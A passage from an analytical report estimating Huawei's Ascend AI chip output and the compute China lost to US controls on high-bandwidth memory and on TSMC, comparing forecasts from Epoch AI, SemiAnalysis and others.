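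Epoch AI bases its 910C estimate on Huawei's stockpile of memory. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, leaving more of the stockpile unused. The amount smuggled is speculative.

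The result is very sensitive to packaging yield. At a 70% yield, the figure used in the previous chapter's worked case, Huawei would have consumed 8.7 million stacks by the end of 2025, and the remaining stacks would make only about 150,000 910Cs instead of 280,000. A lower yield both leaves fewer stacks in stock and wastes more of those that remain.

More than two-fifths of the forecast compute depends on foreign HBM, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026. Without the stockpile or smuggling, the forecast would fall to about 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e, with 950PRs providing three-quarters of that compute. This lower figure is a better measure of what Huawei can make year after year under the controls. Epoch AI expects chips with Chinese-made HBM to reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output then. It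 assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% over the period as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for it.

### Why other forecasts for 2026 differ

Patel and colleagues expected only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's total is at least five times as high, but the two estimates are close for the chips Huawei could make with domestic HBM, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. Patel and colleagues assumed that the foreign stockpile would be gone by the end of 2025 and that nobody would smuggle more. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use, but Huawei later designed the 950PR around it, which accounts for 750,000 of the difference.

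Chips with slower memory are worse at generating answers, but leaving them out of the count was a mistake. A forecast limited to chips with HBM could still reasonably estimate how many Ascends can do that job well. Based on Epoch AI's numbers, that would be 750,000 chips in 2026, fewer than Huawei made in 2025.

Much higher numbers have circulated inside the US government. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the commerce secretary about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. He cited a Bloomberg report that the decision took into account estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Moolenaar objected that it was far from clear China could make the 910C at scale, or at all, without TSMC.

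A few million is much too high for finished chips but about right for logic dies alone, since Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could support over 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited. The officials may have been counting that capacity. Each official number also suited its purpose. Kessler's low estimate supported the case that the controls were working, and the high one supported the case for relaxing them because Huawei was catching up anyway.

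The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of Huawei's production than Epoch AI. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited the institute's estimate that Huawei would produce about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The institute put American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, or about 23 million H100e, so Huawei would produce roughly 230,000 to 470,000 H100e. The American total is almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, so nearly all of the disagreement is about Huawei.

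Bank forecasts are less useful here because they mostly concern money and market share. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein put Nvidia's share of that market at 40% in 2025 and forecast 8% for 2026. IDC put the 2025 share at 55%, so even estimates of past market share depend heavily on the source and the unit counted.

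TrendForce forecast in August 2026 that Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI processors would grow by more than 83% that year. If "high-end" covers everything in IDC's 1.65 million, the 2026 total would be about 3 million. The 1.5 million forecast for Huawei would again be half of the total, so the two forecasts would be compatible.

The next table collects the estimates. Except for Epoch AI's 880,000 for 2026, the H100e values come from counting each 910C as 0.8 H100e, each 910B as 0.4, each Ascend 950 as 0.5 and each B300 as 3.4. Where a source does not name the model, the conversion assumes 910Cs.

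| Year covered | Source and date | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | 507,000 Huawei chips shipped | About 0.2 million |
| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | Capacity for up to 200,000 Huawei chips | Up to 0.16 million |
| 2025 | Huawei's plan in Gulf News, Sept 2025 | 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies in all | Up to 0.4 million |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | 805,000 Huawei chips shipped | 0.58 million |
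| 2025 | McGuire, Dec 2025 | 400,000 (middle) or 800,000 (generous) | 0.32 or 0.64 million |
| 2025 | IDC in Khaleej Times, Apr 2026 | 812,000 Huawei cards; 1.65 million from all Chinese vendors | Models not given |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs, domestic HBM only | 0.20–0.24 million |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan in Gulf News, Sept 2025 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 newer chips | 0.53 million |
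| 2026 | McGuire, Dec 2025 | 1 million (middle) or 2 million (generous) | 0.65 or 1.3 million |
| 2026 | Officials cited by the House Select Committee on China, Dec 2025 | Capacity for "a few million" 910Cs | 0.8 million for each million chips |
| 2026 | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, June 2026 | 1–2% of US output | 0.23–0.47 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million Huawei chips produced | 0.88 million |
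| 2026 | TrendForce in Tom's Hardware, Aug 2026 | Growth above 83%, or about 3 million from all Chinese designers | Models not given |
| 2027 | McGuire, Dec 2025 | 2 million (middle) or 4 million (generous) | 1.0 or 2.0 million |

### What the figures from late 2026 add

Nobody appears to have published a count of Huawei's 2026 shipments yet. IDC's data for 2025 came out in April 2026, so a comparable count for 2026 is probably months away. Until then, the forecasts can only be checked against indirect evidence.

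Huawei's own statements are compatible with almost any number of chips. In September it admitted that it could not supply enough to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has since claimed that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. But Nvidia's chief executive had already said that his company's share of the Chinese market was down to zero, so Huawei could outsell it at almost any volume.

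Revenue offers a slightly better test. Huawei expected, based on orders in hand, to earn about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, 60% more than in 2025, while Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chip output will grow by 88%. Both can be true if the average price fell by about 15%, to $8,000. That is plausible because half of the chips are now 950PRs, which have cheaper memory, although strong demand has reportedly raised the 950PR's price by about 20%. McGuire's generous case of 2 million chips would imply an average price of $6,000, which looks too low unless Huawei keeps many of the chips.

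Among the smaller designers, Cambricon reported revenue of 9.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 107% on a year earlier, according to the China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). MetaX expected growth of 106% to 151% over the same months. Hygon, which also sells ordinary server processors, grew by 58%. These rates are reasonably consistent with TrendForce's figure of 83% for the whole industry.

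If Cambricon earns as much per chip as it did in 2025 and keeps growing at this pace, it will sell about 240,000 chips in 2026, up from about 117,000. Investors had heard that it would ship more than 1 million in 2027. *明年芯片出货超100万颗？寒武纪回应* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that its chairman, Chen Tianshi, told them in October that the company had never communicated such a number, and declined to give any shipment data. The rumored figure isn't absurd, though, because Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). Its target for 2026 is only 13.5 billion, which leaves an average of 43 billion for each of the next two years. At the same revenue per chip, that would be over 700,000 chips a year.

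Cambricon's inventory also shows how sales can differ from production. It grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September 2026, more than the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Chen said the company buys according to both orders and expected demand. It wrote off about 500 million yuan, mainly on aging raw materials. The inventory may include finished chips, which a count of sales would miss. It may also include dies still waiting for other parts, which a count of dies would wrongly treat as finished chips.

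The 950DT is the part of Epoch AI's forecast with the least evidence behind it. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier, but the company's chief executive credited higher capacity, a faster ramp-up and rising prices for ordinary memory. This doesn't show how many HBM stacks CXMT made. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so even a short delay could push most of the 320,000 units into 2027. Losing all of them would cut Huawei's 2026 total by about 160,000 H100e.

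## How much output has the restriction on high-bandwidth memory cost?

Patel and colleagues published the clearest estimate of a loss in September 2025. They forecast how many Ascend chips Huawei would make with the memory it could get, and how many it could make if memory were as plentiful as logic dies. For 2025 they forecast 805,000 and 1,175,000 chips, a loss of 370,000. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 and over 5 million, a loss of at least 4.7 million. If every lost chip is an Ascend 910C, at about 0.8 H100e each, the loss is 0.3 million H100e in 2025 and 3.8 million in 2026.

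The estimated loss for 2026 is more than four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year. The estimate is probably several times too high, mainly because nobody could have sold China as much memory as that lost output would have needed. A loss of between 0.3 and 1.2 million H100e is more consistent with the world's supply of HBM.

### Could SMIC have made the dies?

Five million working 910Cs contain 10 million logic dies. If a fifth of all chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need 12.5 million dies. At Grunewald's figure of 35 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to use about 30,000 wafers a month for Ascends, or half its expected advanced capacity for 2026.

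Half is a lot, given how little SMIC devoted to AI chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could free the wafers by making fewer phone processors. China would not run short of phones, because Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC. But Huawei would run short, and it isn't obvious that it would sacrifice its phone business. It might eventually avoid the choice by making chips in its own factories. The logic-chip part of the estimate looks optimistic but possible.

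It is much harder to believe that Huawei could get enough memory. To finish 5 million 910Cs, it would have to start with 50 million HBM stacks, almost four times the 13 million that Chinese firms had stockpiled.

None of this casts doubt on memory being the scarcer part. Chinese officials apparently agreed. In the 2025 trade talks they asked the United States to relax the HBM controls and, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

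### Why the loss came late

American officials gave Chinese buyers nine months of warning before BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Reuters reported the buying as early as August, in a story The Jakarta Post ran as *Chinese firms stockpile high end Samsung chips* (2024). According to the commentary, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

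Patel and colleagues give the same total but attribute only 11.4 million stacks to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. They explain that Samsung was so willing to sell because it had largely failed to win orders from Western designers of AI chips and had memory to spare. Its Chinese customers passed much of that memory on to Huawei.

Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.3 million working 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%. That is twice as many 910Cs as Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025, so the control didn't limit Huawei's chip production for most of that year.

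The restriction probably did not reduce China's output of AI chips in 2025, because Huawei appears to have ended the year with unused memory. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 4.3 million stacks at the start of 2026. That is enough for 430,000 more 910Cs, which is more than the 370,000 chips that Patel and colleagues say Huawei could not make in 2025 for lack of memory.

Huawei may have been rationing its foreign memory because it knew it could not easily replace it. In that case the control reduced output in 2025 but only delayed the missing chips until 2026. Or the leftover stock may be smaller than Epoch AI thinks. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, although their shipment figures imply that Huawei used only about 7.3 million stacks that year at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei had obtained 10.4 million stacks. Over 2025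 and 2026 together, most of the 2025 loss probably disappears.

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its last 4.3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory during 2026. Those stacks account for nearly two-fifths of the compute the model forecasts for Huawei that year, and Huawei would have to replace that much from other sources in 2027 to match its 2026 output.

### How much memory do smugglers supply?

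Only Epoch AI has estimated the volume, and its estimate is speculative. For 2025, it works out at roughly 1.5 million stacks for Huawei, counted in the stockpile's 16-gigabyte size. For 2026, it is enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 400,000 larger stacks allowing for packaging losses. These amounts are useful to Huawei but small compared with the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought legally.

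Epoch AI calculated these volumes by dividing distributors' revenue by $15 a gigabyte, a price that may now be badly out of date. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) summarizes an investigation by the news site The Information, in which a Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E, the generation most current AI chips use, had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, so $15 a gigabyte means $360 to $540 a stack, which agrees with the broker's old price. The new price is 7 to 11 times as high. If distributors' prices have risen as much as street prices, dividing current revenue by $15 will overestimate the volume of memory by the same factor.

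The smuggling route Stan describes is slow and wasteful. The American rule restricts HBM sold on its own, but its treatment of a package containing a processor depends on the processor's performance. One smuggler therefore runs a firm that designs processors too weak for any data center to want. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry them into mainland China in luggage and car trunks, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp, so even a perfect count of the stacks crossing the border would overstate how many Huawei can use.

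Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe a related route through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries, and believe it still operates. They give no volumes either.

Smuggling may matter more in 2027. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to obtain the memory themselves. This suggests Huawei does not expect to get enough memory from Chinese suppliers.

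### How much could China have bought legally?

A supply-limited estimate of the loss requires a figure for world HBM output, which can be roughly derived from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. In Epoch AI's 2026 forecast, 240,000 Huawei chips contain 96 gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM each, or about 23 million gigabytes in total. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, or about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that this is 52% of world output, which implies a world total of about 3.2 billion gigabytes.

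Huawei's 5 million 910Cs would need 640 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 800 million counting packaging losses. That is 20% to 25% of world production in 2026. Nvidia takes more than half of that production, so China would need 40% to 50% of the rest, which also has to supply Google, AMD, Amazon and everyone else.

It would also have needed a willing seller. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, so the 2024 control can't have blocked any direct sales to Huawei from the largest supplier. That leaves Samsung as the main possible seller. If revenue is a fair guide to volume, a fifth of world output is about 60% of Samsung's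 HBM production.

Samsung also no longer needs Chinese buyers as it did in 2024. By July 2026 it had expanded sales of HBM4, the newest generation, and was sending samples of the next version to major customers. HBM is in short supply for all buyers. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than any other company, is reducing the memory on its flagship chip for next year.

Chinese buyers would have paid a great deal for HBM. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei had raised its quoted price for a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% above its quotes two months earlier. The chip uses four HBM stacks, so at the smugglers' price the memory alone would cost $16,000. If they could have bought HBM legally, buyers willing to pay this much would surely have won some of Samsung's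 output from other customers.

The table below shows how much output different amounts of imported memory would have allowed in 2026. Its figures are calculated from published inputs, assuming eight 16-gigabyte stacks per 910C and an 80% packaging yield. The loss is that output minus the 510,000 chips, worth 0.38 million H100e, for which Huawei still has foreign memory in 2026. Those chips are subtracted because, without the control, there would have been no rush to buy memory in December 2024, no leftover stock and no reason to smuggle.

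| Foreign HBM bought in 2026 | Share of world output | 910Cs from that memory | Chips lost | H100e lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million stacks | 4% | 0.8 million | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| 13 million stacks | 6% | 1.3 million | 0.8 million | 0.7 million |
| 20 million stacks | 10% | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 40 million stacks | 20% | 4.0 million | 3.5 million | 2.8 million |

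Before the announcement, Huawei and Baidu were buying from Samsung at a rate of 8 million stacks a year. That rate includes some stockpiling, but China can now make far more logic dies, so it seems a reasonable low scenario. Buying 13 million would match the entire earlier stockpile in one year. Buying 20 million would take nearly a third of Samsung's output, which seems unlikely in a sold-out market but possible at a high enough price. At 40 million, logic dies would become about as scarce as memory.

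The 13-million-stack case looks like the best single guess. It puts the loss at about 0.7 million H100e, less than a fifth of the figure Patel and colleagues published, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. By 2026 suppliers were mostly selling memory that was newer than the 910C's and came in larger stacks. If Huawei had put the same number of gigabytes into 950DTs, the imports would have produced about a sixth less compute. The losses in the table are also slightly too high, because it subtracts only Huawei's foreign memory and other Chinese designers probably have some too.

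The loss should grow once Huawei's old stock of memory runs out. Huawei would have none left in 2027, so if China would again have bought 13 million stacks that year without the restriction, the loss would be about 1 million H100e, before counting smuggled memory or any extra Chinese production.

### How much HBM has CXMT made?

Forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected 2 million stacks from CXMT. In February 2026 AI Frontiers forecast 7 million from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It calls them "dies", but 7 million would match that number of chips only if they are stacks. Epoch AI starts from wafers and forecasts 240,000 chips with Chinese-made memory, which implies about 1.4 million stacks from CXMT and a small number from XMC.

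The wafer method shows where the difference probably comes from. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. They assume that 35% of memory dies work (the front-end yield) and 70% of stacks survive assembly (the back-end yield), for a combined yield of about 25%. An HBM die covers a little over 100 square millimeters, so a wafer holds very roughly 550 of them. About 190 would work, enough for 24 stacks of eight dies, and about 17 of those stacks would survive assembly.

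Wafers take five months to become finished chips, so CXMT's output for 2026 comes from wafers it started from August 2025 to July 2026. If its HBM line grew steadily through 2026, it started about 86,000 wafers from January to July, and perhaps another 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. At 17 stacks per wafer, that makes 1.5 to 1.9 million stacks, close to both of the lower forecasts. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would give about 6 million stacks, so the 7 million figure may be China's annual rate at the end of 2026 rather than its output during the year.

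News reports from late 2026 point to the lower forecasts, or to figures below them. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report that CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E. In late October, two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, and one of the two people expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales had missed expectations as chip supply tightened, so Huawei was not the only company affected by the shortage.

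A report from December adds little. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated 7 December, describes limited output at the same 20% to 30% yield. It gives no volume and mostly repeats what was known in October, so it is weak evidence of progress. Even if it is right, memory from wafers started in November or December would not reach finished chips until the spring. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could come in 2027. (Risk production is an early run that a manufacturer makes before it has fully proved the process.)

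CXMT's 2026 output therefore has to be mostly older HBM, which it was also having trouble making. Wang and colleagues wrote in June that the company was still struggling to stabilize its supply of HBM3 in stacks of eight and might skip that generation. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. If Downing is right, even 1.4 million stacks may be too high an estimate. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reported that the new design has twice the data-pin density of the memory those two companies now mass-produce, but a better design does little to solve China's difficulty with manufacturing.

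Stacking the dies is part of the difficulty. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, which heats and joins all the dies in a stack at once and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. The method is fast and removes heat well, but thin dies tend to warp, and SK Hynix developed its compound over years with a Japanese supplier that sells it to no one else. Some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's HBM3 yield would not pass 40% until the second half of 2026. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also mentions restrictions on imported equipment.

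The other reason output is low is that CXMT gets more from its wafers by making ordinary memory, which, according to Wang and colleagues, yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and currently earns higher margins. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect HBM's share to rise, mainly because the Chinese government wants it to. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its memory wafers. At 17 stacks per wafer, 125,000 wafers a month would yield about 25 million stacks a year, but CXMT would first have to install the equipment to convert its lines.

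Every stack that CXMT fails to make adds to the loss if the comparison is with unlimited memory. If the comparison is instead with a fixed amount of imports, CXMT's stacks count in both scenarios and cancel out, except that any production that exists only because of the control reduces the loss. Even if CXMT and XMC would have made no HBM without the control, this would reduce the 2026 loss by only about 0.12 million H100e.

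### A chip that does without HBM

Huawei's Ascend 950PR makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Epoch AI infers that its memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones and laptops, because a purported image of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Such memory does not need HBM's difficult stacking or dense wiring, and in early 2026 CXMT was already making enough of it for hundreds of thousands of chips. Each wafer also supplies many more bits than a wafer of HBM.

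In exchange, Huawei accepts slower memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes, as much as the 910C, but moves data at half the 910C's rate and 40% of the 950DT's. The slower rate matters little in prefill, but in decode a 950PR might do only 40% as much work as a 950DT.

How much the 950PR reduces the loss depends on whether Huawei would have built it anyway. Nvidia sells a chip with very similar specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, so processors with slow memory clearly have some use. But Huawei probably would not have made the 950PR half of its production if it could have bought HBM freely. The next table shows the loss under both extremes, assuming 13 million imported stacks.

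| Assumption about the 750,000 950PRs | Chips lost | H100e lost | Bandwidth lost (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei would have made them all anyway | 0.8 million | 0.7 million | 2.5 million |
| Huawei made them only because of the control | Almost none | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |

In the second row, the HBM control barely reduces the number of chips China makes in 2026, but without it Huawei's chips would have had about a third more total computing power and about a third more bandwidth. The 950PR replaces nearly all of the missing chips, but only a little more than half of the missing H100e and half of the missing bandwidth. The actual loss is probably between the two rows, at around half a million H100e.

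A modest supply of foreign memory would have prevented the loss of speed. To turn all 750,000 950PRs into 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, Huawei would need about 90 million gigabytes of HBM, or 3% of world output. The number of chips and their H100e would stay the same, but the total bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 production would rise by almost half.

Data centers can recover some of the lost performance by using 950PRs for prefill and chips with HBM for decode, as long as they have enough chips with HBM. Epoch AI forecasts one such chip for every 950PR in 2026, but most of those chips rely on foreign memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, there would be one for every three 950PRs, and many 950PRs would have to do decode themselves, slowly. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no later Ascend chip with memory as slow as the 950PR's, although Epoch AI thinks that could change if the shortage becomes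 severe enough.

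## How much has losing access to TSMC cost?

The 2020 ban on TSMC making Huawei's chips can reduce China's compute in two ways. Huawei may get fewer logic dies, and the dies it gets from SMIC may calculate more slowly than TSMC's would. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of either loss, so the losses below are calculated from published inputs. They suggest that the ban only slightly reduced the number of chips in 2024 and 2025, because Huawei obtained about 2.9 million TSMC dies anyway, and that it barely reduces the number now, because memory is scarcer than dies. The slower dies matter more and may have reduced China's compute by about 0.35 million H100e in 2026, or by more if TSMC would have given Huawei its best process.

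### The dies Huawei got anyway

The ban hurt Huawei at first. Huawei had planned to produce a 7-nanometer AI chip at TSMC in 2020, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It had buyers waiting, because the Chinese Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to drop foreign technology within three years. The ban kept Huawei from supplying them, which benefited Nvidia. The number of chips Huawei lost in those early years is unknown.

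Huawei later regained access to TSMC's factories through other companies. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through a firm called Sophgo. SemiAnalysis faulted TSMC for weak checks on who its end customers were. The result was the die bank, a stock of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that can be used in both the 910B and the 910C. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, "more than 2 million".

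The higher figure of 2.9 million dies fits the $500 million price better. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. If 80% of them worked, Huawei needed about 45,000 wafers to get 2.9 million dies, or $11,000 a wafer. For 2 million dies it needed 31,000 wafers, at $16,000 each. TSMC's much newer 3-nanometer wafers cost about $20,000, so $16,000 looks high for a 7-nanometer one. This is a weak check, though, because the $500 million and the 2.9 million come from the same analysts.

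Patel and colleagues calculated that the die bank was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies in the bank, leaving none to cover packaging failures. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging.

Actual output was lower. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025. Together these contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies to make them. The die bank could therefore have supplied all of those dies, or 70% to 80% of them if it held only 2 million.

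Teardowns support the view that TSMC supplied most of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. By April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both chips, and according to Patel and colleagues every one contained TSMC dies. This is good evidence about chips sold up to then, but weak evidence about the rest of 2025, when SMIC was increasing production.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpiles in 2026, but no one seems to have confirmed the date. If TSMC supplied all the dies through 2025, only 0.1 to 0.4 million were left for 2026, but the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI forecasts for the year need about 1.1 million. Either SMIC supplied some of the earlier dies or it is making dies for the 910C now. Either way, SMIC has to supply at least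 600,000 dies for the forecast to come true.

### What if the ban had held?

The leak provides a rough natural experiment. Huawei produced about 0.8 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Without the die bank, Huawei would have had only the dies SMIC could make.

It is hard to estimate how many that would have been. Taken literally, Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC in 2025 comes to 2.5 million dies, more than the 1.8 million Huawei needed for its output that year. Yet they also wrote that Huawei's production would have been "much lower" without the die bank, and that SMIC's capacity would be sufficient only by the end of the year.

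Timing may explain the conflict. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished chips, so few wafers started after April 2025 became chips that year. SMIC could have been making many dies by the autumn and still have contributed little to 2025 shipments. In 2024 it was struggling to get production started.

Without the leak, Huawei would also have tried to get more dies from SMIC. At the yield Grunewald assumed for 2026, SMIC would need about 83,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which is less than two months of production at its end-of-2025 advanced capacity. Yields were probably worse earlier, but Huawei could have given up some phone processors to get more Ascend dies. A reasonable guess is that it would have made about half as much compute as it did, or 0.4 million H100e over the two years, which would mean the leak restored the other 0.4 million.

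That amount has to be compared with what Huawei could have made if TSMC had been free to sell it any number of dies. If memory already limited output in 2025, as Patel and colleagues believe, more dies would not have raised it, so the leak canceled the whole loss. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei ended the year with enough spare HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei left that memory unused because it was short of dies, unrestricted access to TSMC would have raised its two-year output to about 1.1 million H100e. The table shows how much of the loss the leak canceled in that case.

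| Output from SMIC's dies alone, 2024–25 | Output restored by the leak | Share of the loss canceled, if Huawei had memory to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 million H100e | 70% |
| 0.4 million H100e | 0.4 million H100e | 54% |
| 0.6 million H100e | 0.2 million H100e | 37% |

If Huawei was rationing its memory instead, the true share is closer to 100%. Overall, the leak probably offset more than half of the loss, and possibly all of it.

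Much of what the leak restored was time. The stockpile of foreign HBM was fixed once the memory control took effect. If Huawei had lacked dies in 2024 and 2025, it could have kept the memory and used it in 2026 or 2027, when SMIC was expected to have dies to spare. So the die bank gave Chinese companies many of their chips a year or two early, but it may not have added much to the total they will eventually get. (An early chip is still worth more than a late one, since AI chips age quickly.)

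Huawei may also have kept getting other chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that shell companies were still ordering network switch chips from TSMC for Huawei's large AI systems, and that TSMC had made Huawei's data-center processor on a 5-nanometer process. Neither counts as an AI chip, but without TSMC, SMIC would have to use its own wafers to make them. The saved wafers matter little in 2026, because memory supply limits AI chip production.

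### How much worse are SMIC's dies?

SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's N3P fits 224 million, about twice as many. More transistors in the same area can do more calculations at once, and smaller transistors use less energy per calculation.

The gap between finished chips is much larger. Working with 4-bit numbers (FP4), Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 PFLOPS, or 13,500 trillion operations a second, while Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform only 2, a ratio of 6.75. Nvidia uses N3P for its newer Rubin chips, not for the B300, which belongs to the previous generation, Blackwell, so this ratio can't be combined directly with the density figures, let alone attributed entirely to SMIC.

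Die area accounts for a large part of the performance gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950. The B300 has two logic dies close to the maximum size of about 850 square millimeters, for a total of up to 1,700, while the Ascend 950's two dies total about 800. If performance rises in proportion to area, this explains a factor of 2.1 and leaves a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI attributes the rest to transistor density, the design of the calculating units, clock speed, power and the paths that carry data around the chip, but does not measure each one. Density can account for a factor of two at most, since the B300's process should be no denser than N3P.

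| Source of the B300's lead over the Ascend 950 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Logic area | About 2.1 |
| Transistor density | Between 1 and 2 |
| Design, clock speed, power and data paths together | Between 1.6 and 3.2 |
| All combined | 6.75 |

The older H100 makes a cleaner comparison. Its single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so it has about the same area as the Ascend 950, but it is about twice as fast. Some of that difference must come from Nvidia's process and some from its design. Huawei also used part of the 950's area for circuits that make the chip easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

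These causes overlap, so the effect of losing TSMC is hard to isolate. A chip made on a less efficient process reaches its heat limit sooner, so designers may have to run it more slowly. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, according to Patel and colleagues. They don't consider electricity a constraint in China, but heat within a single package is a constraint there, as it is everywhere.

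Die size also depends on the foundry. The 950's smaller dies, which suit SMIC's yields, cut the logic area per chip to 800 square millimeters, from 1,330 on the 910C. Compute per 1,000 square millimeters barely rose, from 0.60 H100e on the 910C to 0.63 on the 950, so the newer chip has less peak compute mainly because it is smaller. At the 910C's size, a 950 would provide about 0.84 H100e instead of 0.5.

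### More compute from the same memory

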